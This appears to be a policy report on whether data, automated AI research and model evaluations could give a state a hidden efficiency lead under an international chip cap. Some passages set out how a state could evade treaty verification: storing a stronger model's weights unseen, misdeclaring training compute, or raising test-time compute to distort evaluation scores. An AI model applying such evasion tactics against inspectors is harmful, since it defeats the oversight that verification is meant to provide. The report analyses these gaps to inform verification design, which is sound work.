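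## Does privately or state-held data give an edge when chips are equal?

Patel and Han found that better data can save even more compute than better training recipes, but anyone could download the datasets they tested. A state gets a hidden advantage only from data its rival lacks, or from greater skill at choosing among data that both have.

### Choosing what to train on

Much of the text used in training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers usually discard most of the archive. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one way to decide what to keep. The researchers took sample questions from ten standard benchmarks and trained a small classifier to find web documents that resembled them. They then trained over 500 models, using between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP, on their selection and on other datasets. To reach the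 same performance, models needed 2.1 times as much compute when trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset, as on the researchers' selection, and 4.7 times as much when trained on unfiltered text.

Part of that gain comes from tailoring the data to the tests, since the models did best on the targeted benchmarks but lost some broader ability. But when the researchers targeted 39 different benchmarks instead, the models still did at least as well as those trained on the public datasets. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which uses a small Alibaba model to select documents, reports average savings of 1.27x to 2.42x over other selection methods.

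In the earlier breakout example, a 2.1x saving would cut the follower's time from 289 days to 138, still slightly longer than a 120-day response. A further 1.2x advantage in methods would cut it to 115 days.

Researchers disagree about how much data selection helps in larger runs. The benchmark-matching study finds that small models do best when trained on the top 3% of documents and larger ones on the top 30%, so careful selection matters less as compute grows. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds no clear trend and suggests that the other result may come from extrapolation.

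*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that with enough compute, it is best not to filter training data at all. The paper compares a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample. For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, the paper projects that this would happen at about 10^30 FLOP. A state with 100,000 H100s would need nearly 800 years to do that much computation, so filtering would still matter under a cap.

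All these techniques select from text that both states can download, so the advantage they give is know-how, which should spread like other training methods.

### Would public text run out?

A private archive is more valuable if public text is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while pre-training compute grows fourfold. A chip cap would stop most of that growth in compute, so the shortage would stop getting worse.

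At the size of the breakout run in the example, public text might be just enough. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 58 trillion tokens. One lightly filtered public version of Common Crawl has 24 trillion, so the developer would go through it about two and a half times. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier experiments found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text. But that version of Common Crawl contains many near-duplicates, so the margin is smaller than it looks.

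Companies often train a smaller model on more text so that it takes less compute to run. At 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek V4, the same run would use more than 300 trillion tokens, or 13 passes through the data. A violator who needed only one working system could choose the larger model, but one who wanted to run many copies would prefer the smaller one and so would benefit from a private archive.

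Compute can also make up for missing text. Kim and colleagues looked for the best result they could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They limited how much the models memorised and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimate that the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. In a separate test with mathematical text, several models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained normally on 73 billion.

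That is encouraging for a state with little specialist data, but it would need more chip time. The 5.17 figure assumes unlimited compute, and each model added to the average requires another training run. If the follower had to train three models of the same size to match one of the leader's, its training would take three times as long under an equal cap.

### Expert work, user records and checkable tasks

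The public web has few records of engineers working through week-long problems or of failed experiments. Developers pay experts to write such material, and they also build reinforcement learning environments. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes an environment as a task, the software through which a model attempts it, and a way to grade the result. A programming environment might contain a faulty program and tests that a correct repair must pass. The model can attempt the repair repeatedly, so one environment can keep producing training data as long as the developer has chips to run it.

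In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain call these environments central to how frontier companies train models. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. There seems to be no public measurement of how much training compute a good private collection of them saves.

A company with many users can also learn from records of its models at work. Logs from a programming tool could show which suggestions people kept, which they rewrote, and where an agent got stuck. Sequoia Capital argues that companies can use feedback between product and model to build their accumulated knowledge into the model's weights, citing Cursor, which made a model for its own programming tool. This is an investor's argument rather than a measurement. If it is right, the advantage renews itself, because a better model attracts more users, who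 generate more records.

Serving users takes up chips, so under a cap a state would have fewer left for research. But it could lawfully collect records for years and then switch all its chips to training when it decided to break out.

Private data can also leak. Early in 2026, hackers used a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library, to breach Mercor, a company that supplies expert training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed the companies' training methods as well as personal data. When several developers buy from the same supplier, one theft can expose material from all of them.

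### What police data did for Chinese facial recognition

Governments hold some records that no company could collect for itself. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied what happened when Chinese facial-recognition firms gained access to such data through contracts with public security agencies. One 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

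Firms that win police contracts differ from those that do not, so the economists compared winners with one another. They called a contract data-rich if the local government had bought an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per person, and data-scarce otherwise. Firms in both groups had the benefits of a government customer, but those with data-rich contracts probably had access to much more video. The economists then compared how many software products the firms registered before and after their first contract.

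After three years, a data-rich contract had led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20% on the level before the contract. It had also led to 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 52%. The two groups of firms had been on similar paths before their contracts, and the result held when the economists controlled for firms' age, funding and earlier output. This is fairly good evidence that the data itself helped.

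In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, Yang's tentative explanation is that a firm can use the same algorithm in government and commercial products, so it does not have to choose between them when it assigns engineers. Firms with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and transmitting data, which suggests they learned to handle large datasets.

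### Do state records help a general-purpose model?

The study counted products and did not measure accuracy or training compute, so we can't derive an efficiency multiplier from it. Facial recognition was close to an ideal case for state data, because police cameras record exactly what the software has to recognise and companies had no close substitute. A general-purpose model learns largely from text and code, and more street video would teach it little about AI research.

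The value of state records therefore depends on what the agreement forbids. Health records could help train a system for medicine or biology, and factory records could help train one that controls robots or improves chip production. Tax and court files might help a system monitor citizens. Radar recordings, weapons tests and logs of past cyber operations could greatly help a military system, and a rival may be unable to get such data elsewhere. These are judgments, since there seems to be no study like Beraja and colleagues' of these records.

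If the agreement forbids a system that can do AI research, the most useful records are probably code, experiment logs and researchers' corrections of a model's work. AI companies, rather than ministries, hold most of these. A government could still gain an advantage by ordering its companies to pool their records during a breakout, which competitors would not normally do. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data, but most of it may have little to do with AI research.

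The finding that firms reuse their algorithms may apply here better than the size of the effect does. A company that trained a model on secret military data could reuse the model, or what it had learned about handling the data, in its other work.

### Can a follower make its own data?

A state that lacks good data can use a model to generate some. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. When one third of the text was web pages that a model had rewritten more clearly or as questions and answers, training reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at large data budgets. Training only on rewritten text was no better than training on web text, and training only on machine-written textbooks was worse.

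The comparison was with unfiltered web text, so the gain over a well-chosen dataset is probably smaller. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the projections suggest that synthetic text helps larger models less. Even so, the result favours the follower, because a small model can write the text. Kang and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters and found that models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training data. Open-weight models of that size are easy to get. The rewriting also takes little compute. Generating a token with a 7-billion-parameter model takes less than 1% of the arithmetic needed to train a trillion-parameter model on that token.

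A stronger model seems to matter when the data consists of worked solutions to hard problems, like those DeepSeek curated with R1. The leader can make such solutions with its best model, while a follower can distill them only if the leader gives outsiders access to that model.

A private collection of general text probably gives little lasting advantage, because both states start with the same web pages and can improve them with small models. Expert environments and deployment records are more likely to give a lasting advantage, since a follower has to pay for its own experts and attract its own users. A reasonable guess is that a data advantage halves the compute needed for a general-purpose system, because well-matched documents save about that much compared with a good public dataset. The saving could be much larger for a task on which the follower has no data.

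### Why inspectors would struggle with data

Even a very large dataset is easy to hide. DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, which would fit on one large hard drive at roughly four bytes per token.

An inspector who found the drive could not easily tell what the data was worth. Mohri and colleagues added documents with randomly shuffled words to training data. These documents made a model with 15 million parameters worse, but most of the mixtures that included them improved a model with 330 million parameters once it had trained for long enough. An inspector who tested the data on the smaller model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger one. A reliable test of what a dataset would add to a run of 10^27 FLOP might require more compute than an agreement could safely allow.

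Governments also have good reasons to refuse inspections of data. Surveillance and health records identify citizens, and a competitor may learn from a company's expert data how the company trains its models. Radar recordings can do damage even if a rival never trains a model on them, because they can reveal what the radar fails to detect. Commercial training data contains personal information too. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class-action suits over a breach that exposed contractors' biometric data and pictures of their computer screens.

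Scher notes that negotiators might struggle even to define an improvement in data, and that methods for verifying training data are not ready. Reinforcement learning environments are especially hard to classify because they are ordinary software. For example, the tests a company runs every day to check its programs can also grade a model's attempts to repair them.

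## Can capped chips be turned into AI researchers?

Chips can both train new models and run finished ones. When a model can do part of a researcher's job, the chips that run it add to a state's research workforce. Two states with equal chips and equally good human researchers get different amounts of research labour if one state's model is more capable or needs less compute to run.

### How many AI researchers could 100,000 chips run?

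Suppose an AI system can replace a human researcher and takes c units of compute to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate that a developer with K units of compute for running models can run

copies = A × K / c

where A is the efficiency of the developer's algorithms. The value of c is very uncertain, so the inputs to the following estimate are assumptions, not measurements:

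- The model uses 100 billion parameters to process each token, at two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 operations in all.
- An H100 runs the model at 10% of the chip's rated speed, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. That gives 500 tokens a second, or about 43 million a day.
- A researcher's day of work takes 5 million tokens, including false starts and everything the model has to read.

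Each H100 would then do the work of about 8.6 researchers. Under a 100,000-chip cap, a tenth of the chips would do the work of about 86,000 people, probably more than now work on frontier AI worldwide.

The last assumption is the least certain. If the model needed 50 million tokens to do a day's work, the same chips would replace only 8,600 people. But the ratio of one state's AI labour to another's depends less on these guesses. If the follower's model needs four times as much compute as the leader's to do the same work, the follower gets a quarter of the labour from the same chips.

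Cost is only part of the difference, because a model may be unable to do some research tasks however much is spent on running it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats research as a large set of tasks that all need doing, some of which AI can do and the rest of which humans must do. The tasks left to humans then limit overall progress, however many copies of the model are running.

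Suppose two states each have 1,000 human researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 100,000. Under Tadepalli's formula, with its central value for how easily one task can make up for another, a state whose model can do 90% of the tasks would have 68 times the research capacity of its human staff alone. A state whose model can do 50% would have only 5.5 times, and even unlimited chips would not raise that above 5.9. With equal chips, the first state would therefore have 12 times the research capacity of the second.

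### Does research need more labour or more experiments?

Those figures leave out the chips that researchers need for testing ideas. If experiments are what limits progress, a state could add thousands of AI researchers and gain very little. Economists describe this with a formula that combines experiment compute K and research labour L, each measured relative to its starting level:

R = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

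R is research output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The halves in the formula give the two inputs equal weight, which is a simplification. The next table holds experiment compute fixed and increases labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10x labour | 100x labour | 1,000x labour | Ceiling |
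|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | None |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | 266x | None |

The choice of σ changes the answer by a factor of about 2.4 for a tenfold increase in labour, and by a factor of more than 100 for a thousandfold increase. If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, so once both states had plenty of AI labour, a better model would add little to either side's research.

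Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

They then made one change, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

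The two results conflict because frontier models were growing quickly. Each FLOP became cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment used so many more FLOPs that its price rose faster than wages. The same spending decisions therefore make compute and researchers look like substitutes when compute is measured in FLOPs, and like complements when it is measured in large experiments.

The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They therefore assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, even though that number is the input the second version is about. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development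 compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. Estimates from other industries are mostly lower and imply that unlimited labour could speed up AI research by between 2 and 100 times. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, because they usually come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He also argues that AI researchers can run smaller experiments or stop bad ones early, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. As algorithms become more efficient, experiments need less compute, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

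These are reasons to distrust the low estimates, but they do not measure σ. Davidson's own range rests on a judgment that ceilings below about 30 times today's pace are implausible. Josephson disagrees, because the largest past gains came from methods that needed a lot of compute to find and test.

### Would AI research speed itself up under a fixed cap?

Much of this literature is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster without additional chips or people. A chip cap that left research unrestricted would put states in roughly this situation.

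Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an extreme software explosion, in which better software raises effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. In a separate study, Davidson and Houlden put the chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year at about 60%.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) checked whether the process is already self-sustaining. They multiplied three quantities: how much efficiency improves with more research effort, how much research effort grows with more capable models, and how much capability grows with better efficiency. The process keeps accelerating without outside help only if the product is greater than 1.

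They set the first quantity at 1 because methods and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. The third quantity is about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 / 6.5).

The observed productivity gain per point appears to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

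This conclusion depends heavily on how much efficiency improves each year. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses for all of training, the first quantity is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% figure would be high enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to rise as models improve.

Tadepalli asks instead whether recent rates of progress would be fast enough for an explosion if they continued, and reaches a more open verdict. In simulations that drew each input at random from a plausible range, an explosion occurred 49% of the time, but Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion. The result depends mainly on how quickly models become cheaper to run. The share of simulations with an explosion rises from 0% when that progress is slowest to 85% when it is fastest. Tadepalli's model also leaves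 out experiments, so it excludes the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

A fixed cap might also limit how many useful methods there are for AI researchers to find. If many of the big gains come from methods that work well only in larger training runs, researchers with a fixed stock of chips could discover such methods but be unable to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues counter that developers may have found so many of these methods because their chip stocks kept growing, and that a lasting shortage would lead them to look for methods that work well in small runs.

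Much less than an explosion could threaten a treaty. In the earlier breakout example, a multiplier of 2.4 was enough. AI researchers could supply that by doubling the pace of progress for a year, even if progress never accelerated again.

### What the companies report

Nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from the companies doing it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

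Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, with humans supervising, up from under 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. The 26% also doesn't measure speed. A company could automate a quarter of its tasks and still wait just as long for experiment results.

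In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, but cautions against treating this as three extra researchers for each human one. Even if an agent-workday did equal a human workday, total labour would be only about four times that of the human staff, far below the 100-fold increases in the earlier examples.

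OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the share, which must have started at 1% or less to grow that much and could still be small.

People still have to check much of what the models produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, according to Fortune (2026). A government unsure whether it could trust its own models would have a similar reason to keep people in the process, so it would get less labour from its chips than a simple count of model copies suggests.

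Independent tests show a similar gap between doing research tasks and doing research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models may do better.

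Agents also seem to run out of ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but had nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results are from a single run, but if they are typical, a state could not get the work of 86,000 researchers by running one model 86,000 times.

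Evidence on the overall pace of progress is mixed. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

METR then assessed Anthropic from the inside and, on 5 November, estimated that progress there had about doubled. According to an online explainer by Globaia, METR's benchmark trend differs from Anthropic's published one mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

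METR's estimate is the best available because METR is independent and saw models that the public has not. But it covers one company whose chips were not capped, so some of the acceleration may not carry over to a fixed stock of chips. If it did carry over, the effect would be large. In the earlier example about talent, one state's research moved about twice as fast as the other's, and the gap between their methods reached a factor of 11 after two years.

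### What AI labour costs in other uses of chips

A chip that runs an AI researcher cannot run an experiment or train a model at the same time. How a state should divide its chips among these uses depends on σ, and the economists disagree about its value.

Suppose two states each have 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 H100s, and at first use all the chips for experiments. Each then moves enough chips to AI labour to maximise its research output. The leader's model does 8.6 days of work per chip per day, as assumed earlier, and the follower's model does a quarter of that. For simplicity, assume both models can do every part of a researcher's job.

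| Elasticity of substitution | Share of leader's chips moved to AI labour | Leader's research output | Follower's research output | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.9x | 1.8x | 1.1x |
| 0.83 | 24% | 5.9x | 4.1x | 1.4x |
| 1 | 50% | 15x | 7.4x | 2.0x |
| 2 | Nearly all | 217x | 55x | 4.0x |

If experiments are a tight bottleneck, the leader's more efficient model gives it almost no advantage, because both states soon have all the labour they can use. If labour easily replaces experiments, the leader gets nearly the full fourfold benefit. The last row stretches the formula far beyond anything observed, so its multiples are unreliable, but in every row the leader's advantage over an equally capped state grows as AI labour becomes a better substitute for experiments.

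During a breakout, AI researchers use chips that could otherwise go to the forbidden training run. In the earlier case, where methods improve threefold a year and a state can add each improvement partway through its run, the follower needs 208 days and the leader, with a multiplier of 3, needs 85. Suppose each state moved a fifth of its chips from the run to AI research, and this doubled the pace of improvement. The follower's breakout time would fall to 192 days, but the leader's would rise to 91, because its run is too short for the faster improvement to make up for the missing chips. The leader's AI researchers would have to speed up progress about 2.6-fold to keep its breakout time at 85 days.

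AI labour is therefore more useful before a breakout than during one. If the agreement caps chips but leaves research free, a state can lawfully run AI researchers for years and save what they find. It can then switch every chip to training without moving any from where inspectors counted them.

### A workforce stored in a file

As models take over research work, part of today's talent gap could become a gap in stored model weights. Human researchers have careers, colleagues and travel records that inspectors can look for, and Scher points out that inspectors could also interview them. He considers AI systems much harder to detect and trivial to copy, especially small models that run on consumer hardware. However, he thinks closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

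A state could keep the advantage without running the model, by storing the weights on a drive and using a weaker model in its declared data centres. When it decided to break out, it could load the better model and have a larger research workforce the same day, with no recruitment for anyone to notice and no change in its chip count.

How long such an advantage lasts depends on the agreement's other terms. If the agreement limits only chips, the follower can train an equivalent model. If its methods are as good, training a model that took 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days. But if the agreement also limits new training runs to 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's draft treaty would, the follower cannot lawfully train a similar model in a single run unless its methods become about 100 times as efficient. A state that had finished its model before signing would then keep an AI workforce that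 nobody else was allowed to build.

The same property makes the advantage easy to lose. A rival that steals the model file gains as many AI researchers as its chips can run, whereas recruiting a scientist adds only one person. A follower with few experienced people and plenty of chips would gain the most from such a theft. The leader would therefore have good reason to keep its best model off any machine that outsiders could reach, and to say nothing about how good it was.

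## Can tests of each side's models reveal a hidden lead?

Inspectors can assess know-how only indirectly, by testing the models it helps produce. If two states train models with the same amount of compute and one model is clearly better, its developers probably have better methods or data. An agreement could therefore require each state to submit its best model for a capability evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do) and declare how much compute was used to train it. The other side could then use the score and the compute figure to try to estimate an efficiency multiplier.

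### From a test score to a multiplier

The calculation needs a rate of exchange between test scores and compute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a model gains about 6.5 points each time effective compute rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Suppose the leader's model scores S_L after a run of C_L FLOP, and the follower's scores S_F after a run of C_F. The leader's multiplier relative to the follower is then

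A = (C_F / C_L) × e^((S_L − S_F) / 6.5)

If both states declare 10^26 FLOP and the scores are 157.1 and 150, A is 3. In the earlier breakout example, a multiplier of 3 was enough for the leader to finish before the other side could respond. The next table keeps the true multiplier at 3 and changes one thing at a time.

| What happens | Score gap | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Both states declare honestly | 7.1 | 3 |
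| Leader uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP but declares 10^26 | 14.3 | 9 |
| Leader uses 10^26 FLOP but declares 3 × 10^26 | 7.1 | 1 |
| Follower gains 5 points by distilling the leader's model | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Leader's model gains 5 points by computing for longer during the test | 12.1 | 6.5 |

An undeclared training run makes a state look more skilled than it is, so a tester could mistake a violation for good research. A leader that wanted to hide its skill could overstate the compute behind its model, for instance by running chips on work that adds nothing to the model. When the follower distills the leader's models, that also hides part of the leader's advantage.

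Even with honest declarations, the multiplier would have a wide margin of error. Epoch's confidence interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is nearly 11 points wide, and a difference of 11 points changes the multiplier by a factor of more than five. The exchange rate is also an estimate. At 5 points instead of 6.5, the same two scores would give a multiplier of 4.2, and at 8 points, 2.4.

The formula puts Moonshot at 8.3 times OpenAI's efficiency in the earlier comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5, or about 3.6 times after adjusting for general progress between the two releases. But both compute figures are outsiders' estimates. In a treaty, the formula would be little use unless inspectors could check the declarations.

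### What governments have found in Chinese models

Two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, have come closest to such testing so far. They compare Chinese models with older American ones but don't account for training compute, so they estimate how far behind the Chinese models are in time rather than a multiplier for compute efficiency.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, was the first large comparison, covering three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In CAISI's report that December on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model solved 40% of the tasks on one cyber benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5, but slightly beat GPT-5 on a set of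 competition mathematics problems.

For later reports CAISI borrowed a technique from the design of school exams, called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Statisticians find the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, so they can compare models that took somewhat different tests. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

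CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeated the exercise on another Chinese model, with a separate estimate for cyber skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested the same two models on cyber tasks only. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute also had the models try a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

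| Model | Tester | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All domains together | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |

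The two bodies used different cyber tests, and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is some reason to trust the four-month figure. But GLM-5.2 is four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a long network task. If methods improved sixfold a year and explained the whole lag, four months would mean a multiplier of 1.8 and seven months 2.8. The 2.4 that mattered in the breakout example falls between them. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, partly because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so its figures are a poor guide if the forbidden system does AI research.

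Kimi K3 shows how much a model's broad ranking can differ from its results on a specific test. In July 2026 it ranked third in the world on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). That same month, a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) measured how well it could exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The leading models were able to run their own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, with about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any. On a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

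Easy tests can hide a lead. In CAISI's results, five models, two of them Chinese, all scored 95% or more on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Their scores differed widely on a private benchmark in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

### Who chooses the tests?

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also writes the rules that keep advanced chips from China. A wide gap between American and Chinese models makes those rules look effective. When the department published the DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". NIST lists advancing American leadership among the purposes of CAISI's work.

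The centre may not control what it publishes, either. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models. The letter also says that the White House removed one CAISI director in April after four days, and that the next resigned in July. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, but a rival government would worry about the same things.

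Chinese developers publish higher figures for their own models. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old rather than eight. Under the sixfold assumption, a two-month gap implies a multiplier of 1.3, and an eight-month gap implies 3.3. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming benchmark.

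CAISI probably has a stronger case than DeepSeek. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check it was running the model properly, and included questions that developers had not seen. DeepSeek chose which results to report. But Beijing can't inspect a private benchmark, and if it could, Chinese developers could train on the questions. For both states to accept a test, they would have to write it together and keep it from their own companies.

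Testers would also need equal access to both sides' models. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers because Z.ai had released the weights. CAISI also tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary users can't do. A Chinese tester who had only the public versions would see many refusals and might conclude that American models were worse at cyberattacks than they are. Something like this may have affected a ranking of cyber skills, reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), that put a DeepSeek model second in the world in October.

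The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese models' test scores make Chinese methods look better than they are. The committee wants tougher measures against Chinese AI, so its finding isn't neutral, but testers still face this problem because a score doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from another model.

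### The same model, two scores

A model that can work for longer usually does better. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the effect by raising the limit on tokens per task. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million increased scores on software engineering tests by about 25%. No model finished a 32-step network attack until the limit was at least 30 million.

The institute also estimated the length, in human working time, of the longest cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. It was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. At the smaller budget, this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, so the larger budget made as much difference as 13 months of progress, which is longer than any lag in the earlier table.

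Extra tokens helped newer models more than older ones, so a low token limit can make a leader's advantage look smaller. This doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison of Chinese and American models much. When UK AISI repeated the short cyber tests with 50 million tokens and more tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American one. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

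Two models given the same number of tokens may use very different amounts of compute. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, so the same money would buy about 70 times as many tokens from DeepSeek's model. Prices are only a rough guide to chip use because they include profit margins and discounts. But under a chip cap, what matters is what each state can do with the same number of chips for the same time, and a test on those terms might narrow the gap. The commentator thezvi makes the opposite complaint about Kimi K3 in *On Kimi K3*, saying that Moonshot ran its benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than similar tests of American models.

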